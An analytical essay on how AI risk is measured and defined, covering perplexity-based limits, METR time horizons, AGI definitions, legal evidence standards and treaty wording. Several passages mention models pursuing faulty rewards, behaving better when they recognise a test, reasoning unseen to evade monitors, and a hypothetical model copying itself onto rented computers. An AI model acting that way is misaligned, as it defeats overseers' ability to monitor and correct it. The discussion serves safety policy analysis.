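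He also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer can therefore measure a model's loss precisely and still have little idea what dangers the model poses.

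The number can still inform risk assessment. A low loss is a reason to give a higher probability to "other", Kaplan and Garrick's category for unforeseen accidents. It would be reasonable to take more care with a model whose loss is far below that of any earlier model, because no one has experience with such a model.

The timing is also uncertain, because an exact definition doesn't settle whether progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 in November. Its successors would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the recent rate, but would take nearly a year and a half at the old one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change of pace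 is an artefact of the measurement. The blogger thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November OpenAI published a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under the proposal, developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The proposed test for the first limit is whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. The proposal calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations.

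The proposal is less exact than perplexity, the measure it relies on. A column in the Argentine newspaper Infobae, *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), points out that the proposal sets no number or deadline and names no referee. Perplexity also seems poorly suited to showing how smart a machine is "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models of the time. By that measure, AI passed the human level years ago, long before anyone thought of it as superintelligent. Since human performance is not a useful reference point on this scale, a limit would have to rest on evidence about what models do at a given perplexity.

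Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (not the risk analyst of the same surname), replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Pachocki had conceded this too, since a model that reasons step by step before answering becomes far more capable without any change in its loss. Kaplan used OpenAI's models as examples, comparing their losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

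| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to about 140.

In Kaplan's example, allowing o3 is a more serious error than stopping GPT-4.5, because the rule would have missed the most capable model in the table. Stopping GPT-4.5 isn't clearly a mistake. OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length, as it had trained o1 and o3, and with that training it might have overtaken them both. Someone who wants to limit what a model could become has reason to look at its loss before that training begins. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can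 do, not the most. Low loss is therefore a reason for caution, but a model with high loss isn't necessarily safe.

OpenAI can answer that it never proposed a limit on loss alone. But "alongside other evaluations" doesn't specify how to combine them, so two companies could commit to the same wording and make opposite decisions about the same models. Suppose the limits are a loss of 0.89 and a capability score of 145. If crossing either limit stops a model, the rule stops both GPT-4.5 and o3. It stops neither if a model has to cross both, because GPT-4.5's capability score is too low and o3's loss is too high.

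The second drawback is that developers could easily distort the measure once it mattered. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. The fullest account of Kaplan's argument outside his own article is *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A developer could raise a model's loss by changing how its learning slows down at the end of pretraining, or by training it to do something besides predicting text, without making the finished product any worse. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a lower score on a broad set of benchmarks, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could more easily catch the lie.

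Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of artificial task environments. If the reward in one of them is faulty, a model can learn to pursue the reward instead of doing the task. As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated test for misaligned behaviour, on which lower scores are better. The smallest of four recent Claude models scored 3.19 and the most capable scored 2.67, with the other two in between.

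This is rather weak evidence, as he partly admits. The most capable model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it knew. More capable pretrained models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. This was OpenAI's main worry. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. That is possible, but neither company has shown whether monitors will improve faster than models' ability to reason without writing it down.

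Kaplan would add other measurements, including a capability score taken after all the training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but some of them come late. A developer can measure loss during pretraining, but can't test whether the finished model evades its monitors until that model exists. It makes sense to use loss as an early warning and the later tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and the two companies are closer to agreeing on this than the dispute suggests.

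### A clear definition and a noisy measurement

Perplexity is easy to measure but hard to interpret. The time horizon that METR estimates for AI models is harder to measure, but its importance is easier to understand. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Most people can see why it would matter if a machine could do a week's work by itself.

To estimate a time horizon, METR gives a model many tasks, finds out how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve. In a simple version, the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

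$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%.

METR put $h$ for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, between 5 and 66 hours, as Understanding AI reports, and called the measurement "extremely noisy". With $\beta = 1$, a model at the bottom of that range would have a 38% chance of finishing a task that takes a person eight hours, and a model at the top would have an 89% chance. An employer would treat the two very differently. The top of the range is also more than two years of progress ahead of the bottom if time horizons double every seven months, or about fifteen months ahead if they double every four.

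The range was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to defeat the model. A scale that stops at 100 kilograms has a similar problem with a horse. The definition of weight is clear and the scale may be accurate, but it can show only that the horse weighs more than 100 kilograms. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

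The human times are also uncertain. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as if it were known exactly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that this assumption substantially affects the time horizons of individual models. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

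The rate of progress held up much better, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It is easy to see why. If the time horizon grows as $h_0 \, 2^{\,s/T}$, where $s$ is the date and $T$ is the doubling time, and every human time is wrong by the same factor $k$, then the estimate becomes

$$k \, h_0 \, 2^{\,s/T}.$$

The error changes every time horizon but not $T$. A person whose bathroom scale reads 10% too high can still tell how quickly they are losing weight in percentage terms. But the error would affect $T$ if it grew with task length, which could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data. So METR's measurements are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what a particular model can do.

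The definition's usefulness also depends on which tasks it covers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues, much as Epoch AI's researchers did, that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. He compares forecasts from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. The length of research task that OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. If he is right, people who use the chart to predict when AI will do a year of research by itself will probably expect it too soon. But breaking into a computer may be a tidy task, since an AI system either gets in or it doesn't. A benchmark that exaggerates progress in research could therefore still be a fair guide to the danger from hacking.

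### Who chooses the weights?

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built from people's scores on many kinds of test. From it they take ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, vision, speed and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability contributes up to 10% to a total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

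GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, OpenAI's newest main model at the time, scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories. The breakdown is more informative than the total because it shows what the systems lacked. It also gives people who disagree about whether AGI is close something specific to argue about.

The total depends on the choice to add the scores with equal weights. Suppose one system scores 90% on every ability, while another scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth, long-term memory. Both total 90%, but the second would forget every conversation. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would still give the first system 90%, but it would give the second zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a high total can hide a crippling weakness. No experiment can show which rule is correct, because that depends on what people want the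 score for.

The choice of abilities raises a similar problem. The ten abilities suit a comparison with an educated person, but they leave out persuasion and deception, as do Krakauer's five benchmarks. A system could therefore become much more dangerous without its score rising, or gain ten points for memory without becoming any more dangerous.

In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare many definitions of AGI and argue that choosing among them involves value judgments, though people usually present the choice as technical. For example, the common definition based on "economically valuable work" counts a nurse's paid care for a patient but leaves out a daughter's unpaid care for her father. A company that aims at AGI in this sense has decided which human abilities are worth matching. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many more people to take part in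 that decision, including those whom the current definitions leave out.

They are right that a definition can't be neutral about what matters, and this is a strong objection to letting a few companies define the goal of AI research. It has less force against measurements of particular dangers. Whether a system can break into a hospital's computers is a question of fact, and people with very different values can watch the same test and agree on the result. Their values affect which dangers they choose to test for, such as break-ins rather than lost jobs, and how much risk they consider acceptable. A hospital manager and a translator could accept all of a system's test scores and still have good reasons to disagree about whether its risks are acceptable.

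## What must be shown before a loosely specified threat justifies action?

People who accept the same evidence about a danger can still disagree about whether it justifies action. Courts have had to settle this question for chemicals, hormones and antibiotics that scientists suspected were harmful without knowing how harmful. Some courts required much more evidence than others, but in the three most cited decisions, the courts neither required proof of harm nor accepted a merely imagined danger as grounds for action.

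### Benzene, hormones and antibiotics

Benzene, a chemical in petrol and many solvents, can cause leukaemia when people breathe a lot of it. In the 1970s American employers could expose workers to 10 parts per million in the air, until the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit to 1. OSHA had little data on the effects of such low levels and relied on a general policy that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless someone shows otherwise. Industry groups sued, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled against the agency.

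Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, said that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million of benzene more likely than not presented a significant risk. Stevens left the agency to decide what "significant" meant, but gave two clear cases. If a drink of chlorinated water has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk is not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well act. The test is vague because these risks differ by a factor of a million, but the four justices thought an agency could still apply it.

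"More likely than not" applies to the claim that the risk is significant, not to the harm itself. If there is a 60% chance that benzene kills one in 500 exposed workers, OSHA can act, even though any particular worker will almost certainly survive the exposure.

The justices worried about how much power OSHA's policy would give the agency. Thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens, and an agency that never had to show how dangerous they were could impose enormous costs for little benefit. But OSHA could have made a better case with evidence it already had. Industry witnesses had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is at most one worker in 2,000, which isn't far from Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. OSHA rejected that estimate, but in 1987, after making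 its own, it set the limit at 1 part per million again.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled on a European ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada had challenged the ban. WTO rules require a government to base such a ban on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body decided that the assessment need not show a risk above any minimum size, and that a government may sometimes follow a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. The assessment could also count the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones, but not the uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove that a substance will not hurt anyone.

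The Europeans lost because their evidence was too general. They had studies suggesting that the hormones could cause cancer, but the studies did not deal with the traces that remain in meat. One expert estimated that treated meat would give breast cancer to one woman in a million. The Appellate Body noted that this could mean up to 371 people in the European Union, though about half that would be closer, since the estimate covered only women. It gave the figure little weight because it did not come from the expert's own research on hormone residues in meat. This mistake is easy to make when a threat category is loosely defined, because evidence about some of its members can look like evidence about all of them.

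The EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, was more permissive in 2002. Farmers were feeding animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Danish scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and to related human medicines, and that the resistance would spread to people. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Danish doctors did not yet use those medicines, and that the EU's own scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The EU still banned virginiamycin as a feed additive, and the court upheld the ban when Pfizer, the drug's only manufacturer, sued.

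The judges said that a ban cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Officials must carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, but they need not prove that the risk is real or wait until people fall ill. They could disagree with their scientific committee if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality, and they had such reasons, including a new experiment on live rats. In a second case that day, the same court upheld a ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, which the committee had not assessed. Segnana explains that the judges let officials rely partly on the committee's opinions about other antibiotics. The WTO had rejected a similar inference about one of the hormones because nobody had shown how closely it resembled the hormones scientists had studied.

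The table gives a rough idea of how each decision would apply to an invented feed additive.

| Evidence about the additive | Benzene (1980) | Hormones (1998) | Pfizer (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove that it is harmless | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Similar additives are dangerous, but nobody has studied this one | Probably not enough | Not enough | Possibly enough |
| A few respected scientists who studied it think it is harmful, and most disagree | Enough only if a significant risk is more likely than not | Possibly enough | Possibly enough |
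| It more likely than not kills one person in 1,000 | Enough | Enough | Enough |

These courts were interpreting particular laws, so we can't infer from their decisions how much evidence a sensible person needs. Congress could have made companies prove that workplace chemicals were safe, as it had for some other substances. The courts were also judging expensive restrictions. Stevens noted that OSHA could still require air monitoring and medical tests for workers whose exposure was below the limit, to find out whether the limit was too high. Townspeople who have heard only a rumour about strangers can likewise post a lookout before they have enough evidence to evacuate.

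### When "it could happen" is enough

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied warnings that rest on even less evidence. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, was writing about nanotechnology, much of which people knew only by what it was supposed to do. He calls an argument of the following kind a "mere possibility argument":

1. Doing A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
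3. Therefore nobody should do A.

The mere possibility of harm is sometimes a good reason to act. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it could be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even if nobody has reason to think it is. He loses nothing by putting it down. But people can invent such arguments without limit, since almost anything a person does could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

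Hansson proposes two tests for claims that an action A could lead to a bad outcome B. A claim fails the test of alternative effects if A could, no less plausibly, lead to something at least as good as B is bad. For example, insect-sized robots might attack people, but they might also gather intelligence that prevents a war. A claim fails the test of alternative causes if something as bad as B is no less plausible when nobody does A. The fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor seems to fail this second test, because any other useful technology could do the same.

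Both tests can be applied to the warning that superintelligence could kill everyone and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a halt. It describes even a 10% chance of human extinction as reason enough, and it favours stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. A 10% chance is more than a bare possibility, but it is also useful to test the warning without that figure.

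Superintelligence could also save everyone, perhaps by stopping an engineered plague that would otherwise kill us all. If this is no less plausible than the warning, the two possibilities cancel out. A supporter of the halt can reply that a halt is reversible, unlike extinction. This is a good answer to someone who is impatient for new inventions, but not to someone who will die before they arrive. It also doesn't address the plague, since extinction during the halt would be just as permanent. The bare warning therefore fails the test of alternative effects, and its supporters need evidence that superintelligence is more likely to kill us than to save us.

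The warning about superintelligence passes the test of alternative causes if extinction would be less plausible without superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen worries less about a machine that escapes control than about "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies that would let a small group kill nearly everyone. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) accepts that people might discover such recipes by themselves, but he thinks superintelligence would add to the danger because it could quickly find recipes that people would have needed centuries to find, or would never have found. If he is right, the warning passes this test, but it then rests on the claim that machines would greatly speed up destructive research rather than on a bare possibility.

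There is some evidence for the warning, though much of it is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the evidence instead of estimating a probability, since an exact probability would be hard to justify. It calls a risk "highly plausible" if good evidence supports it and "weakly plausible" if only poor evidence does, and it rates loss of control over AI as weakly plausible. That may be enough to break a tie between two bare possibilities, and is a good reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't establish the 10% chance of extinction that the argument for a halt relies on.

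Hansson also suggests taking a possibility more seriously if it is new, has no limit in space or time, or would disturb a complex system that is in balance. Extinction caused by AI has at least the first two. This is a reason to investigate it before most other unproven dangers, not evidence that it will happen. But Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* warns that unrealistic scenarios can distract people from more urgent problems.

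### The precautionary principle

Officials who act before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union*, say it was originally meant to give governments a basis for protecting the environment from severe or irreversible harm when uncertainty prevents a full analysis of risks or costs. Critics complain that it can forbid everything. For example, a new pesticide might poison people, but without it a crop might fail and people might starve.

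The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 by limiting the cases to which a strong version of the principle applies. He recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- the people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that this choice guarantees
- the other options have outcomes they cannot accept
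- all the outcomes they consider are realistic.

A halt to superintelligence meets some of these conditions more easily than others. We lack reliable probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable. But a person with a fatal disease that AI might cure cares a great deal about the possible gains. The two sides also disagree about whether extinction is a realistic outcome, so Gardiner's principle can't settle their dispute. It could help people who already agree that the danger is realistic and who don't expect to gain much.

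Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires a precaution to be consistent with the principle behind it. Suppose someone wants to ban AI research because there is some chance, however small, that it will cause a catastrophe. There is also some chance that enforcing the ban will start a nuclear war, so the same principle forbids the ban. She has to require stronger evidence of harm, so that the principle counts against the research but not the ban. Steel also wants people to choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Posting a lookout does well on both requirements, because it is cheap and unlikely to cause a disaster.

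Many versions of the principle take effect only when the probability of harm passes a threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which is about whether AI systems can suffer, points out that people who are too uncertain to tell whether a case is above or below the threshold can't be confident about how to apply the principle.

This matters less when the precaution is cheap. If a precaution costs $c$ and would certainly prevent a loss of $L$, it is worth taking on average when the probability $p$ of the loss satisfies

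$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

A precaution that costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000 is worthwhile if the probability of the loss without it is above 0.1%. People whose estimates range from 2% to 50% can therefore agree to take it. If the precaution costs $200, the threshold is 20%, and they will disagree.

### Must a warning explain how the harm would happen?

Sceptics often ask for a step-by-step account of how a danger would lead to disaster, and so do some AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a rule from Meta's framework under which a catastrophe counts as plausible only if someone can identify a causal pathway to it and define a threat scenario that can be simulated.

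The best reason to ask for a specific scenario is that other people can check it. Wilkins could test the death ray because somebody had specified how it would hurt a pilot. In Nielsen's more recent example, a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent machine to design a deadly and very contagious virus. A sceptic can ask whether such a virus is biologically possible, whether the machine would refuse, and whether anyone really wants to end the world. Nielsen answers the last question by citing Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s. He thinks the best objection is that society would find other ways to prevent the attack, such as controlling the equipment for making viruses. People can investigate these questions without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

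A scenario can also be useful when nobody knows how likely it is. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Officials can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone would have the legal power to stop it. They can do this without first settling whether the danger has crossed some threshold, a dispute that can block action altogether. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for instance, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years.

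But a scenario can persuade people for bad reasons. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

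The second figure should not have been higher, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. For any events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A).$$

The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which probably made the break easier to imagine. Adding details to a warning about AI can win it support in the same way, even though each detail is another thing that could turn out differently. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a 33% chance.

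People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a danger because they have refuted one scenario for it. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues gave people lists of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the lists left out several major causes, people did not raise the probability of "all other problems" nearly enough. Ruling out a scenario should lower the estimate of the total danger only by as much as that scenario contributed to it.

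Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) accepts that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein did not go to President Roosevelt with a mere intuition about nuclear weapons, but with claims about which materials could sustain a chain reaction. Nielsen sees three reasons why it is harder to do this for superintelligence:

- If a person can describe a path to disaster, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find it.
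- A convincing argument will probably lead people to prevent the disaster.
- The most convincing argument would be a workable plan for killing everyone, which nobody should publish.

A warning still needs evidence despite these difficulties. A path that people can describe is useful because it shows part of what a more intelligent machine could do. If an engineer persuades a town to repair its dam, preventing the flood does not weaken her argument. Governments can also have experts examine dangerous details in private, as they do with weapon designs.

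In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer goes further in doubting that people can describe the danger. He expects a superintelligent machine to have options that humans could not have dreamed of. Nobody can give a direct example, since a human would have had to think of it, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed vast numbers of them and release them beside the ants' colonies to hunt. Some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before the humans kill them. The ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they could not have warned one another about it.

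The story shows how a danger could be real but impossible for its victims to describe. But unforeseen options can also be good. In another of Conitzer's stories, the humans protect the ants from meteorites, though the ants don't know what a planet is. "It will do something we can't imagine" is therefore a mere possibility argument that fails the test of alternative effects. It becomes a warning only if we have some reason to think the machine's choices would be bad for us, such as evidence about its goals.

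### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and others who fear superintelligence often compare it to a chess champion. An amateur can predict that the champion will beat him without predicting any of the champion's moves. If he could predict them all, he would be just as good at chess. By analogy, people could know that they would lose to a superintelligent machine without knowing how.

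The part about chess is true, and we can even put numbers on it. Chess players have ratings, and a player whose rating is higher by $d$ should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 the expected score is 0.91, and with a lead of 800 it is 0.99. So it is wrong to say that nobody can predict a defeat without a scenario.

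Chess ratings are based on recorded games in which a champion and an amateur have each played hundreds of opponents, under the same rules, with the same pieces and undisputed results. No such record exists of contests between humanity and a superintelligent machine. The starting position also matters, because a champion who starts with only a king can't checkmate even a beginner. People start with control of the power stations and the chip factories, although they could give some of that control away.

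The comparison is most useful for deciding what evidence to collect. Researchers can record how often AI systems break into networks that skilled people are defending, or do forbidden things without a human monitor noticing. These contests test only some of the abilities that matter, and today's systems may be a poor guide to much stronger ones. Still, if AI systems kept winning by growing margins, that would support the warning even if nobody could explain how they won. The townspeople on the coast have evidence of this kind, but only from one contest, in which the next town fought these strangers and lost.

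A warning therefore doesn't always need a scenario, but without one it needs a track record or other evidence about the particular danger. Nielsen thinks people disagree about superintelligence partly because some are more comfortable than others with simple models and rules of thumb. He compares this to the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström used different simple models of the climate and reached opposite conclusions about whether people could warm it. Researchers didn't begin to build satisfactory models until the 1950s. Arrhenius turned out to be right, but in 1910 it would have been hard to tell which of the two models to trust.

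### Does it matter where "superior" begins?

Suppose the townspeople do have enough evidence to estimate probabilities. They think the strangers may only be able to trade, may be strong enough to raid the harbour, or may be strong enough to destroy the whole town.

| What the strangers can do | Probability | Houses lost | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Raid the harbour | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
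| Destroy the town | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

The expected loss is 103 houses. One townsman says that strangers who can raid the harbour already have "superior technology". On his reading the probability of superior technology is 0.4, and the average loss if the strangers have it is 257.5 houses:

$$0.4 \times 257.5 = 103.$$

His neighbour uses the phrase only for strangers who can destroy the town. Her category contributes $0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 100$ houses, and the possible raid, which she counts separately, contributes the other 3. They get the same total because they differ only in which strangers they use the phrase for.

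They will go wrong if they combine his probability with her loss. That gives

$$0.4 \times 1{,}000 = 400,$$

nearly four times the correct figure. If a wall would prevent every loss and costs as much as 200 houses, this mistake will lead them to build it when the expected loss doesn't justify the price. Combining her probability with his average loss gives about 26 houses, and could lead them to reject a wall that costs only 50. The mistake is a numerical form of equivocation, the fault that Müller and Cannon allege in the argument for AI risk. A reader makes it if he takes a forecast of "superintelligence" in a loose sense and multiplies it by the harm that only a much stronger machine could do. The proposal for a halt avoids it by attaching its 10% to extinction itself.

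The townspeople need to know more than the total. They might reasonably give up more than 103 houses to avoid any chance of losing the whole town. They also need to know which losses a precaution would prevent. A wall that keeps out raiders but not an army would save 3 houses on average, however the town defines "superior technology".

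## How do treaties, laws and AI safety rules define threats that are hard to define?

The two townspeople could leave open where "superior technology" begins because nothing depended on the answer. But somebody has to decide whether a rule applies to a particular case. If the town orders every ship with superior technology to anchor a mile from the harbour, the owner of a fishing boat with a new compass needs to know whether the order covers him.

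In 2017, New York City's council created a task force on the city's use of AI. O'Shaughnessy (2022) recounts that its members could not agree on what counted as an "automated decision system". One city agency argued that the proposed definition might include formulas in a spreadsheet. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force was trying only to define which systems needed oversight. The council could have warned residents about unfair decisions by computers without a precise definition, but an official drawing up a list of systems has to decide whether spreadsheets belong on it.

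### What a legal definition needs

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, distinguishes three purposes for defining it: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. A definition that suits one purpose may be useless for another. Engineers can use the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI to see what their systems lack. A law that applied only to systems with a perfect score, however, would exempt one that could design a deadly virus but lacked long-term memory.

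The legal scholar Jonas Schuett has proposed six requirements for legal definitions. They should cover everything the law should cover, leave out what it has no reason to cover, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2021), Schuett argues that existing definitions of AI fail the most important requirements and that lawmakers should not use the term to set the scope of a law. He recommends that they instead name the main sources of risk, such as a technical method (reinforcement learning), an application (facial recognition) or a capability (physically interacting with the environment).

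This advice helps but doesn't remove the vagueness. A thermostat that turns on a boiler interacts with its environment, so a lawmaker who follows Schuett still has to decide how much interaction counts.

The requirements can also conflict. In the 1990s American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations a second. This definition was precise but inflexible. If computer speeds double every eighteen months, they rise from a tenth of the limit to just above it in five years. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reports that officials had to raise the limit six times within a decade. The controls still did little to stop America's adversaries from getting the computing power they needed.

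A precise word can also make a rule easier to evade. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile that would carry a warhead into space and bring it down before it completed an orbit, so the ban arguably did not apply. The negotiators wanted to keep such weapons out of space and used "in orbit" as a proxy for that aim. A limit on AI could fail in both ways, because computers keep improving and developers have an interest in staying just outside the definition.

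### Weapons made of weather

In the 1970s governments worried that armies might one day use earthquakes, tidal waves or storms as weapons, though hardly anyone knew how. The United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972, hoping to wash out its enemies' supply routes, but it was hard to tell how much extra rain had fallen. The negotiators of the 1977 treaty on environmental modification therefore had to describe weapons that mostly did not exist.

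The negotiators defined the weapons largely by their effects. In the treaty text quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, each country promises not to make hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to harm another member country. The negotiators then agreed on what the three adjectives meant. The United Nations treaty series prints their understandings, and a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) summarises them.

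| Word in the treaty | What the negotiators understood by it |
|---|---|
| Widespread | covering roughly "several hundred square kilometres" |
| Long-lasting | continuing for months, or for about one season |
| Severe | "serious or significant disruption or harm to human life", or to resources and other assets |

These understandings are still somewhat vague. "Several hundred" has borderline cases, and the definition of "severe" uses two other loose words. But a government that floods 5,000 square kilometres can't plausibly deny that the effect was widespread. Because the treaty joins the words with "or", the government also can't excuse the flood by showing that the water drained away in a week.

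The same words can have different meanings in different rules. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibits warfare that causes "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to nature. Under this rule, the damage must meet all three conditions, and lawyers usually take "long-term" to mean decades. The negotiators of the weather treaty said their definitions applied only to that treaty, which was sensible because the two rules have different purposes.

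The treaty also limits the ban by mechanism, covering only techniques that work through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes. When Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, the smoke covered a huge area and the fires burned for months. But several legal scholars concluded that the treaty did not apply, because Iraq had damaged the environment without turning a natural process into a weapon. A definition based only on effects would have covered the fires, but it might also have covered a large conventional bombing campaign, which the negotiators were not trying to ban.

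UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* reports efforts to clarify or remove the treaty's three restrictive words. Critics can fairly object that these words permit smaller attacks. It is hard to say whether the treaty has prevented any large attacks, because nobody has learned to do things like steer a hurricane. But it does show that governments can agree on a rule about a weapon before anyone can describe how the weapon would work.

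### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are much less mysterious than weather weapons, and armies already use some. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Code and Conflict* dates the start of government talks on them to 2013, but governments still haven't agreed to a ban or any other new binding rule. Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

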